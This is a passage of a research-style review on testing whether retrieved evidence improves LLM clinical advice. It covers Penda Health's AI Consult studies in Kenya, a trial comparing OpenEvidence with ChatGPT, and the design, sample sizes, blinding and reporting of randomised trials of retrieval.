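Retrieval probably supplied few of the right answers the physicians saw. On the team's own benchmark, which included the questions used in this study, the same model, Llama 4, scored only 1.4 points higher with retrieval than without it. The citations may still have made physicians more willing to accept the right answers, but testing this would require a group that saw the answers without citations. Retrieval helped Llama 4 more on dermatology cases published after the models' training ended, raising its accuracy by 10.9 points.

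Both benchmark figures cover only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the total. The physicians' questions came from the same subset. A clinician using such a system in practice would also ask questions that can't be answered from its library.

Some researchers plant wrong advice to get more cases to study than a good model's natural errors would provide. Chanda and colleagues cite one such study, in which flawed suggestions lowered accuracy even though the participants had received training in AI. They also cite an experiment in which citations, even random ones, increased people's trust in a model's answers. That experiment varied the sources, but it recorded the stated trust of non-experts, not clinical decisions.

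A registered trial listed by DecenTrialz, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, plants serious errors in the advice for three of six written cases. One group of physicians sees the advice alone. The other first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a color beside each recommendation that signals how much confidence to place in it. This design can show whether such warnings protect physicians from bad advice. It doesn't test the effect of sources, because the trial doesn't vary the evidence.

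### OpenEvidence against GPT-4

One completed trial directly compared a retrieval product with a general model. Tundra Space's copy of the registry record lists Montefiore Medical Center in New York as the sponsor and the trial's name as PRECISE (*Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*). The team randomly assigned internal medicine physicians in New York and Boston to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. Each physician worked through cases based on real patients in a single 90-minute Zoom session, according to TrialX. Six raters who did not know which tool a physician had used scored the answers from 0 to 100%.

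Copies of the registry record differ on the trial's size and status. PlainTrial still lists the trial as recruiting, with a target of 26 participants. AI Analytics' copy, updated in April 2026, lists it as complete with 27 participants, while Tundra Space's copy, updated in August, lists 41. The August figure is probably the most reliable because it is the most recent, although both later copies give December 30, 2025 as the trial's end date. The team does not appear to have published any results.

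Even clear results would not isolate the effect of retrieval because the products differ in more than what they search, as in the benchmark comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models. Equal scores could mean that retrieval did nothing or that it made up for a weaker model. ChatGPT can also search the web unless someone turns that feature off. Since every participant had an AI tool, the trial can't show whether either tool improved on ordinary practice.

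According to OpenEvidence, one group in NOHARM, a randomised study of 101 US physicians by researchers from Stanford and Harvard, could use any tool they liked and chose OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. This shows which product physicians prefer, but it isn't evidence that the product's sources improve their decisions.

### A background check in Nairobi's clinics

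The largest studies in live care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which checks it for errors. A green mark means there are no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician may open. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

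*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, and in total 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

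| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, the panel found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. With the tool, the rates were about 29% and 49%.

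The table covers only the last seven weeks. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The software also generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but kept them hidden, so Penda could compare how often each group ended a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first the rates were similar, at 35% to 40%, so many clinicians with the tool were not seeing the alerts or not acting on them. Penda made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reductions in the table are therefore the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it.

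Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but hardly changed in the other group. AI Consult may therefore have improved some decisions before it gave any advice about the patient concerned.

The error rates have two weaknesses. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The reviewers also judged visits from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes. Without the tool, a clinician who asked the right questions but didn't record the answers could appear not to have asked them. Fuller notes could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the drop in inappropriate prescriptions.

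Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Among the cases that staff reported to Penda's safety system, one patient in each group died. The first was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the clinician. The second was an infant with low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alert. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed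 the advice, although nobody can know whether either patient would have survived.

### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested AI Consult in a registered trial designed to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same medical record without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

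The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

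Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The odds of failure (patients whose treatment failed divided by patients whose treatment did not) were 1.08 times as high in the AI group, which slightly favours care without the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, this odds ratio was 0.77, in favour of the tool. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

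Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the groups' patients come from different places. In a hypothetical example, clinic A sees sicker patients and most of its clinicians have the tool, while clinic B sees healthier patients and few of its clinicians have it.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 36 of 1,200 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
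| Clinic B | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 39 of 1,500 (2.6%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

The real clinics were also uneven, with Kawangware contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, and Pipeline contributing 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause if failure rates differed between clinics. Adjusting for the officer could also have contributed, because a busy officer with many failures counts heavily in the raw totals and less in the adjusted result.

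The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it compares similar patients, and it was the trial's main analysis. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. The interval makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. There is also some uncertainty because the team lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could shift the result.

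### How the guidelines reached the model

AI Consult is supposed to follow Kenyan guidelines, but it doesn't search for them. According to Korom and colleagues, the software sends GPT-4o the patient's details and a fixed prompt that summarizes relevant guidance. The treatment prompt includes fluid volumes for dehydrated children, zinc for all cases, and the first-choice antibiotics for urinary infections in Kenya. It also includes a warning that Zefcolin, despite sounding like an antibiotic, is a cough syrup. For most other conditions, the prompt instructs the model to check that treatment agrees with national and World Health Organization guidelines, but doesn't quote those guidelines.

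The trial used the same method. Agweyu and colleagues write that system prompts set the model's role and limits to support alignment with national guidelines, and they describe no search step. They call the tool in the earlier study almost identical. GPT-4o therefore received no retrieved evidence in either study. It had a short, fixed guideline summary, structured information from the patient's record and what it had learned in training.

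For many alerts, even the source of the medical advice is uncertain. If AI Consult recommends zinc for a child with diarrhoea, the advice may come from the prompt, but GPT-4o very probably learned it in training as well, so the answer is overdetermined, as in the metformin case. For conditions that the prompt didn't cover, the model had to rely on its training. Some clinicians noticed gaps, and one asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies.

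Some useful alerts may have needed no medical evidence. Penda wrote the prompt so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, and a simple rule could do the same. Penda had built such rules into its medical record before it used language models. The rules and other quality work raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda had no comparison group.

The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving clinical officers access to AI Consult as a whole, whether or not they followed its advice. A clinic needs that estimate when deciding whether to install the tool. The trial can't show what would have happened if GPT-4o had run without the guideline summary, or if a search had supplied the full guideline for each patient.

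### Better plans, similar recoveries

Researchers distinguish process outcomes, which measure what clinicians did, from patient outcomes, which measure what happened to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between them. A change in mortality matters more than a change in a treatment plan, but it is harder to attribute to the model because many other things affect mortality.

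In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the reviewers did not know which visits had involved the tool.

There was much less evidence of improvement in counts of what clinicians did. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the other group received antibiotics. Among those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group and 24% in the other started treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also had similar rates of incorrect malaria prescriptions. These comparisons included few patients, so they could have missed real improvements. Even so, part of the gap may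 be between what clinicians wrote and what they did, rather than between what they did and how patients recovered. The tool let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a plan could get a better rating partly because the model had written some of it.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it justified only 28% of the time.

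Even a real improvement in treatment may have little effect on recovery in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, points out that many patients have conditions that clear up without much care. In the first of the two Kenyan studies, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of ordinary visits, yet in the trial only 2% of patients without the tool had a treatment failure. If every failure came from such an error, and all errors were equally risky, avoiding 12.7% of the errors would prevent 12.7% of the failures, or about 2.5 per 1,000 patients. The trial's result is compatible with a benefit of that size and with no benefit at all. The benefit would be larger if red alerts tend to catch the most dangerous errors, and smaller if many failures are unrelated to treatment.

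Patient-reported outcomes can look better when care is worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients prescribed inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those prescribed only appropriate ones. Patients who want an antibiotic may look for one at another clinic if the first correctly refuses. This was an unplanned comparison of patients who may have differed in other ways, but it shows why a tool that reduces unnecessary prescribing could make some patient-reported outcomes look worse.

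The trial did find one difference in spending. Antibiotic costs were $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult after adjustment, while running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. The team did not plan this analysis in advance and did not include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Few other trials have tested language models in live care. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. Neither tested advice to clinicians about a diagnosis or prescription. A trial in intensive care could yield more information per patient, because deaths and serious complications are far more common there. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* lists one such randomised trial, which had not begun recruiting by May 2026.

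## Designing a randomised test of the evidence itself

The Nairobi trial compared clinical officers who had AI Consult with officers who didn't, and the model behind the tool received no retrieved evidence. A trial of the evidence needs groups that use the same model but differ in the retrieved evidence it receives. Vollmer and colleagues did this in the laboratory by running each model with and without the oral cancer guideline. A clinical version would give clinicians answers produced with or without retrieved evidence, then follow what they prescribe and how their patients fare. The main obstacle is the number of patients needed, because retrieval probably has a smaller effect on patients than the whole tool, and a trial of 9,347 patients could not establish an effect of the whole tool.

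### Three arms

Suppose a network of clinics plans to give its clinicians an assistant that answers questions about their patients. It could randomly assign them to usual care, to the model without retrieval, or to the same model with retrieval. If U, M and R are the shares of patients whose treatment fails in these arms, the trial has three estimands:

- M − U is the effect of access to a model that has only the patient's record and its parametric knowledge.
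- R − M is the effect of adding retrieval for clinicians who already have the model.
- R − U is the effect of installing the complete system.

R − U is the sum of the effect of the network without search and the effect of adding search, so a trial that compares only the complete system with usual care can't separate the two. If treatment failed for 2.0% of patients under usual care and 1.5% in both other arms, the system would reduce failures, but adding the search would not reduce them further.

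The two arms with a model should use the same model version, instructions, patient's record and screen layout, and differ only in the retrieved text. Even then, retrieval changes more than the content of the answers. In the oral cancer study, it also made them much shorter. If busy clinicians read short answers more carefully, part of R − M is due to length. A clinic choosing a product wants that part included, but a researcher interested only in the effect of the passages' content could tell the model to write about 250 words in both arms.

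The trial also needs to define usual care, because many clinicians now use AI outside trials. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues let the comparison group use its routine information resources. In a US trial, those would include OpenEvidence, and a clinician whose assigned model has no search could look up the guideline there, which would shrink R − M. The smaller difference is still the right estimate for a hospital whose staff can search for themselves, but it understates the effect of the evidence. Blocking outside searches would change the question being tested and would be hard to defend to patients, so the trial should record them instead.

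### What the model receives and what the clinician sees

Retrieval gives passages to the model and usually shows them to the clinician as citations. A factorial design, which varies these two factors independently and tests every combination, can separate their effects.

The software runs the same search for every question in all four groups. In the first group it discards the results. In the second it shows them to the clinician under a neutral heading such as "related guidelines", beside an answer that the model wrote without them. In the third it gives them to the model and removes the citations from the answer. In the fourth it gives them to the model and shows them to the clinician, as a normal retrieval product would. The table shows the share of cases in which the clinician prescribes the right dose, using the invented figures from the earlier discussion of direct and indirect effects.

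| | Clinician doesn't see the passages | Clinician sees the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't receive them | 50% | 80% |
| Model receives them | 85% | 90% |

Each comparison between cells has its own estimand.

| Comparison | Effect | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% − 50% | 40 points | Retrieval as products normally deliver it |
| 85% − 50% | 35 points | Giving the model evidence that can reach the clinician only through the answer |
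| 80% − 50% | 30 points | Showing the clinician evidence beside an answer from memory |
| 90% − 80% | 10 points | Giving the model the evidence when the clinician sees it anyway |
| 90% − 85% | 5 points | Adding visible sources to an answer already written with them |

The 10-point comparison is useful because it tests retrieval-augmented generation against a cheaper alternative, a chatbot alongside an ordinary search engine. If the difference were zero, a clinic could install the chatbot and search engine separately.

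Factorial trials are popular partly because every patient provides data on both factors. Averaged over the two columns, giving the passages to the model adds 22.5 points. Averaged over the two rows, showing them to the clinician adds 17.5. But the two routes overlap so much that neither average describes a system anyone would install. Showing the clinician the passages adds 30 points if the model lacks them and 5 if it has them. The difference, −25 points, is the interaction between the two factors. Estimating it as precisely as one of the averages takes four times as many patients, so a team that expects the routes to overlap should plan the trial around the cells it cares about.

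The group in which only the model receives the passages is the hardest to build. An answer that begins "the guideline now recommends" reveals its source even without a citation, so the instructions must forbid such phrases in all four groups. Clinicians may also trust an answer less when it has no citation, and that loss of trust is part of the effect of hiding the citation.

### Whom or what to randomise

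The software could randomly assign a condition to each query, or to each patient, clinician, clinic or period of time. Randomising smaller units gives more comparisons for the same number of patients, but makes it easier for one condition to affect results under the other.

| Unit | How the conditions can mix | Where learning goes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One patient's care may draw on both kinds of answer | Into the clinician's next question, in either condition |
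| Patient | One clinician treats patients in both groups | Into the next patient's care, in either condition |
| Clinician | Colleagues talk and share patients | Mostly stays in the assigned group |
| Clinic | Staff or patients move between clinics | Stays in the assigned group |
| Time period | A patient's care may span two periods | Carries over into the next period |

Randomising by query works well if the outcome is the clinician's next decision, such as the dose she enters right after reading the answer. It works badly if the outcome is the patient's recovery, because a patient whose visit involved four queries may have had two under each condition. A clinician who notices that sources appear only sometimes may also repeat a query until they do. The analysis then has to use the condition the software first assigned.

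Agweyu and colleagues rejected randomising by patient because officers could not realistically alternate between working with the tool and without it. This objection is weaker when the trial compares the same model with and without retrieval. The software can switch the search on and off while the screen looks the same, so the clinician doesn't have to change how she works. She can still remember a dose limit from one patient and apply it to a patient in the other group, which makes the groups more alike.

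Even assigning the tool by clinician did not fully separate the groups in Kenya. The team excluded 306 consultations in which patients saw officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Officers worked in separate rooms but could still discuss cases. Agweyu and colleagues expect any remaining contamination to have made the tool look less effective than it was.

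They describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but don't mention doing so separately within each clinic. The groups ended up with very different numbers of patients at some clinics, as the earlier figures for Kawangware and Pipeline showed. Randomising officers within each clinic would make such imbalances less likely, though it can't control how many patients each officer sees.

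If the trial randomises any unit larger than a query, such as a clinician, the questions may differ between groups. A clinician who gets useful sources may ask more often or about harder cases. A difference in average answer quality could then come from the questions rather than the evidence, so the main analysis should include every patient, whether or not the clinician asked anything.

### How many patients

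For a trial that randomises individual patients, the usual formula for the number in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two arms. The 1.96 sets a 5% two-sided risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each arm needs about 10,800 patients. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

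A trial that assigns whole groups of patients together, such as all those who see one clinician, is a cluster trial. It needs more patients because those who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With m patients per clinician, the number of patients must rise by the design effect:

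design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table uses 90 patients per clinician, as the Kenyan team planned, and an assumed correlation of 0.01. These values give a design effect of 1.89.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm, randomised individually | Patients per arm, randomised by clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,300 |

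The Kenyan team assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. That correlation would lower the 20,400 to 16,200, while a correlation of 0.05 would raise it to 58,800. None of these figures allows for dropout. For comparison, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 medical trials published up to April 2026, before the Kenyan one. The median trial had 100 participants and the largest had 2,671.

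Each additional patient per clinician adds less information. At a correlation of 0.01, a clinician can contribute no more information than 100 independent patients would, however many she treats. A trial to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% therefore needs at least 108 clinicians per arm. The Kenyan trial had 52 and 51, so under this assumption, running longer would not have been enough to give it 80% power for that effect. Randomising by clinic makes the problem worse. With 600 patients per clinic and the same correlation, the design effect is about 7, and each arm needs 75,400 patients from 126 clinics, whereas Penda's trial had 16 clinics.

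Comparing the model with and without retrieval is likely to need the most patients. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients under usual care, 1.75% with the model alone and 1.5% with retrieval. Detecting the difference between 1.75% and 1.5% takes about 40,100 patients per arm if the trial randomises individuals, or 75,900 if it randomises clinicians. If the team treats all three comparisons as equally important and splits the 5% risk of a false finding between them, each arm needs about a third more patients.

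These figures favour randomising by patient, as long as clinicians don't apply too much of what they learn from one patient to the next. For the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, if a quarter of the benefit spills over to patients in the other group, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375 percentage points, and the trial needs 18,500 patients per arm instead of 10,800. That is still slightly fewer than the 20,400 needed when randomising by clinician, but the trial would underestimate the benefit by a quarter.

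### Crossover and stepped-wedge trials

In a crossover trial, each clinician works under both conditions in random order, for example with retrieval for one month and without it for the next. Comparing her two months removes lasting differences between clinicians, such as skill or the kind of patients they see. If every clinician treats m patients in each month, the design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

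where η is the correlation between outcomes of her patients in different months. With 45 patients a month, ρ = 0.01 and an assumed η of 0.008, the design effect is 1.08. Each condition then needs about 11,700 patients, and 259 clinicians could supply them for both. The ordinary cluster trial would need 453 clinicians and nearly twice as many patients.

The saving depends on the first month not affecting the second. Clinicians in the first Penda study seemed to learn from AI Consult's alerts, so a month without the tool after a month with it would differ from never having had it. A crossover between two versions of one assistant is less prone to this problem, but a clinician who reads the metformin guideline in March will still know the limit in April. A gap between the periods would help only if she forgot the limit, which is undesirable. The trial could instead use the crossover for facts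 that change from patient to patient, such as retrieved laboratory results, because remembering one patient's results helps little with the next.

A stepped-wedge trial suits a network that intends to install the system everywhere. All clinics start without it, and a few at a time switch to it in random order until all have it. The plan below has three groups of clinics.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
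|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On |

The "on" months fall later than the "off" months, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of the system. Suppose that retrieval has no effect, every group sees the same number of patients each month, and treatment failure falls with the season from 2.4% to 2.2%, 1.8% and 1.6%. The average failure rate is then 2.23% with the system off and 1.77% with it on, so the system appears to reduce failures by almost half a percentage point. Comparing clinics within the same month correctly shows no effect, but only months 2 and 3 include both conditions. Analysts usually fit a statistical model that estimates the effect of each month, and the result depends on that model being right.

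This design has a further weakness for language models. If the vendor updates the model in month 3, most of the patients who benefit are in the "on" condition. A parallel trial runs both arms throughout, so it would expose them equally to the update.

### Choosing an outcome

Most health systems cannot run a trial of retrieval alone when the outcome is as rare as treatment failure in primary care. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, affecting 0.3% to 0.4% of patients in the Kenyan trial. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

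Process outcomes such as treatment errors are much more common than treatment failures. If retrieval lowers the share of visits with a treatment error from 50% to 45%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 1,560 visits per arm to detect the change. Detecting the same proportional fall in treatment failures, from 2.0% to 1.8%, would take about 73,100 patients per arm. Process outcomes may be more strongly correlated within a clinician because of prescribing habits. Even with a correlation of 0.05 and 20 reviewed visits per clinician, about 3,000 visits per arm would be enough.

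A process outcome is a sensible main measure of what retrieval adds, with patient outcomes collected to watch for harm. The process outcome should already have a known link to health, such as the share of metformin prescriptions that exceed the safe dose for the patient's kidney function. Agreement with a guideline is a poor choice when the search also supplies that guideline, because the retrieval arm could score higher by copying it even where it fits the patient badly. Independent experts should judge whether the treatment suited the patient.

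A team that insists on measuring patient outcomes can run the trial where bad outcomes are more common. In a hospital ward where treatment fails for 20% of patients, a trial could detect a fall to 15% with about 900 patients per arm. This is the same relative improvement as a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

The trial could also randomise only the cases in which retrieval changes the advice. The software can write both answers before the clinician sees either, compare the recommended drug and dose, and choose between the answers at random when they differ. Suppose they differ in 10% of visits, and that in those visits retrieval lowers treatment failure from 5% to 2.5%. Across all visits, failure would fall by only 0.25 percentage points. If the overall failure rate without retrieval were 2.0%, an ordinary trial would need 92,400 patients across its two arms to detect that fall. The trial of disagreements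 would need about 1,800 patients, which means screening about 18,000 visits. Some answers will differ through random variation, which dilutes the effect. The team also could not ethically give a patient the worse of two answers when experts would agree which was worse.

### Keeping the system fixed

The Kenyan team used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o throughout, with a temperature of 0.1 to keep random variation low. It also set a maximum answer length and published the full instruction prompt. Model settings can affect accuracy. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o's accuracy on emergency cases fell from 100% to 89.4% when researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1.

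A team testing a retrieval system should fix and record the model, the prompt, the document collection and its date, the method of splitting documents, the search and ranking models, and the number of passages passed to the language model. Ko and colleagues point out that even an exact version name can't identify a system that combines a model with a local set of documents. A commercial website may also add hidden instructions or a web search, and the search could supply retrieved text to the arm meant to have none. The team therefore needs an interface that lets it control both the instructions and the search.

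Retrieval is largely meant to keep answers current, so freezing the documents conflicts with its purpose. If a regulator issues a drug warning during the trial, the clinics have to act on it. The team can plan dated updates to the collection and, outside the retrieval system, send urgent warnings to clinicians in every arm. The trial then estimates the effect of retrieval with those updates included, as they would be in ordinary use.

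It is harder to keep the same model throughout a long trial. At the Kenyan trial's pace of about 800 patients a week, enrolling 40,800 patients would take about a year, and enrolling 174,600 would take more than four. Vendors replace their models faster than that. If the model has to change, switching both model arms on the same day keeps the comparison fair, although the result becomes an average over two versions. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer versions are likely to perform better.

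### Who can be blinded

Clinicians will always know whether they have an AI assistant. In the Kenyan trial, the patients and the research assistants who telephoned them did not know which group they were in. Two physicians separately reviewed each reported event without seeing the group or the tool's advice, and a third decided if they could not agree.

A trial of retrieval can go further and blind clinicians to whether an answer used the retrieved passages, as long as only the model sees them. The team should test the blinding by asking clinicians to guess which answers used the passages, because removing citations is often not enough. In the oral cancer study, the surgeons could still tell which answers had used the guideline after the citations were removed.

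Experts who review treatment plans face the same problem if clinicians paste the assistant's wording into their notes. Reviewers could instead receive a standard list of the drugs, doses, tests and referrals the clinician ordered.

### Why the evidence must be true

The laboratory's most informative test is to change a limit in the passage and check whether the answer changes too. No version of this test is acceptable with live patients, because a false limit could lead to a harmful dose and would not benefit the patient. Relying on the clinician to catch the error would be reckless, because physicians in the dermatology study usually gave up their own correct answer when CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it. Warning everyone that some passages are false would make the trial safer, but clinicians would then read the passages differently than usual.

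Withholding true evidence can be ethical where there is equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which arm is better for patients. Equipoise arguably exists for general medical questions, since ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's benchmark scores. The argument is much weaker when the answer depends on a hospital's own protocol or last month's guideline, which the model can't have learned. A trial could withhold retrieval only for general questions, but its result would then apply only to those questions, where retrieval probably matters least. In every arm, the hospital's existing checks for allergies and drug interactions should stay on.

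A network could also randomise which true evidence the software retrieves. Where two current guidelines recommend different drugs and experts accept both, the software could choose at random which guideline to retrieve. If clinicians prescribe each drug more often when the software retrieves the guideline recommending it, the evidence caused the difference. When a guideline changes on a point that doesn't affect safety, the network could add the new version to its clinics' collections in random order over a few weeks, as a small stepped-wedge trial.

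Tests of false evidence should use simulated cases. Each clinician could work through 12 written cases, four with the true passage, four with an altered one and four with none, with the versions rotated so that every case appears in all three forms across the group. The share of prescriptions that match the altered limit would measure how much a false passage affects the model and the clinician together. The team would tell participants beforehand that some material may be wrong, and afterwards tell them exactly which material was wrong. The result won't transfer directly to a clinic, since participants may check more carefully because they know they are being tested, or less carefully because no patient is at risk.

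Live trials need independent monitoring even when all the evidence is true. The safety board for a trial in Kenya reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn against concluding that care was equally safe in both groups, because they had not set in advance how large a difference in harm they would need to rule out. A team that wants to show that withholding retrieval is harmless would have to set that margin before the trial starts.

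### What the reporting guidelines require

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, the main guideline for reporting trials of medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Trial authors should report which version of the algorithm they used and whether it changed, how they selected and handled the input data, how people worked with the system, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors. None of the 14 items requires a separate test of retrieval or any other component. CONSORT-AI also predates medical language models that use retrieved evidence, and the general checklist has since changed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary by the European clinical research network ECRIN, describes the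 30-item checklist that replaced the 2010 version.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for an earlier stage, when decision-support systems are evaluated live on a small scale. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist of 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Items to report include the system's intended use, its users and its place in patient care. The guideline's developers considered recommending that teams improve a system during the evaluation but left this out. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, a trade-press article, reports that opinions were mixed because such changes can make results harder to interpret.

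Newer guidance does mention retrieval. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) contains 44 items agreed on by 57 contributors, mostly specialists in AI for radiology. Under REFINE, authors should describe any retrieval-augmented generation and external tools, give the full prompt and its history, and report the settings that control randomness. One item covers how different prompting strategies affected performance, which is the closest REFINE comes to isolating a component. No item calls for a comparison with retrieval switched off. REFINE's developers suggest using CONSORT-AI for a trial's design and REFINE for the model. According to Ko and colleagues, under another checklist, MI-CLAIM-GEN, authors should name the retrieval and embedding models as well as the base model. The embedding model turns text into numbers so that a search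 can compare meanings.

A trial could therefore satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI and REFINE while comparing a complete retrieval product with no product at all. The checklists exist to make authors describe what they did, so this isn't a fault in them. The people who design, fund and approve the trial are responsible for choosing its arms.

Many trial reports still omit basic details of the AI system. In 2024, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials of medical AI and found that only about 20% stated the algorithm's version. Ko and colleagues scored 74 reports of generative AI trials and found full details of the version in 23% and the system prompt in 27%. Citing CONSORT-AI made no clear difference to whether authors reported the version. Another team would need these details to rebuild the arm without retrieval, and more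 to rebuild the arm with it.

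## Following the effect from evidence to advice to patient

If a three-arm trial found that treatment failed less often when the model had retrieval, the result would not show how the evidence helped. Evidence reaches a patient through five steps: the search finds a relevant passage, the passage changes the model's advice, the clinician reads the advice, the advice changes her decision, and the decision changes the patient's health. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) points out that even a gain in a model's test score combines access to documents with the model's use of them. A trial result also depends on the three steps that follow in the clinic.

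An effect can shrink quickly between evidence and patient, as these invented numbers show. In 10,000 visits, the search might find a relevant passage 6,000 times, and that passage might change the advice 1,200 times. If clinicians read half of the changed advice and act on half of what they read, 300 decisions change. If one in 20 of those changes prevents a treatment failure, retrieval prevents 15 failures and lowers the failure rate by 0.15 percentage points. A trial that counted only failures would probably miss this effect, but records of each step would show that 900 of the 1,200 changed answers never affected a decision.

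### What to record

| Step | What the clinic needs to record |
|---|---|
| Search | The query, the text and rank of every passage, and the version of the document collection |
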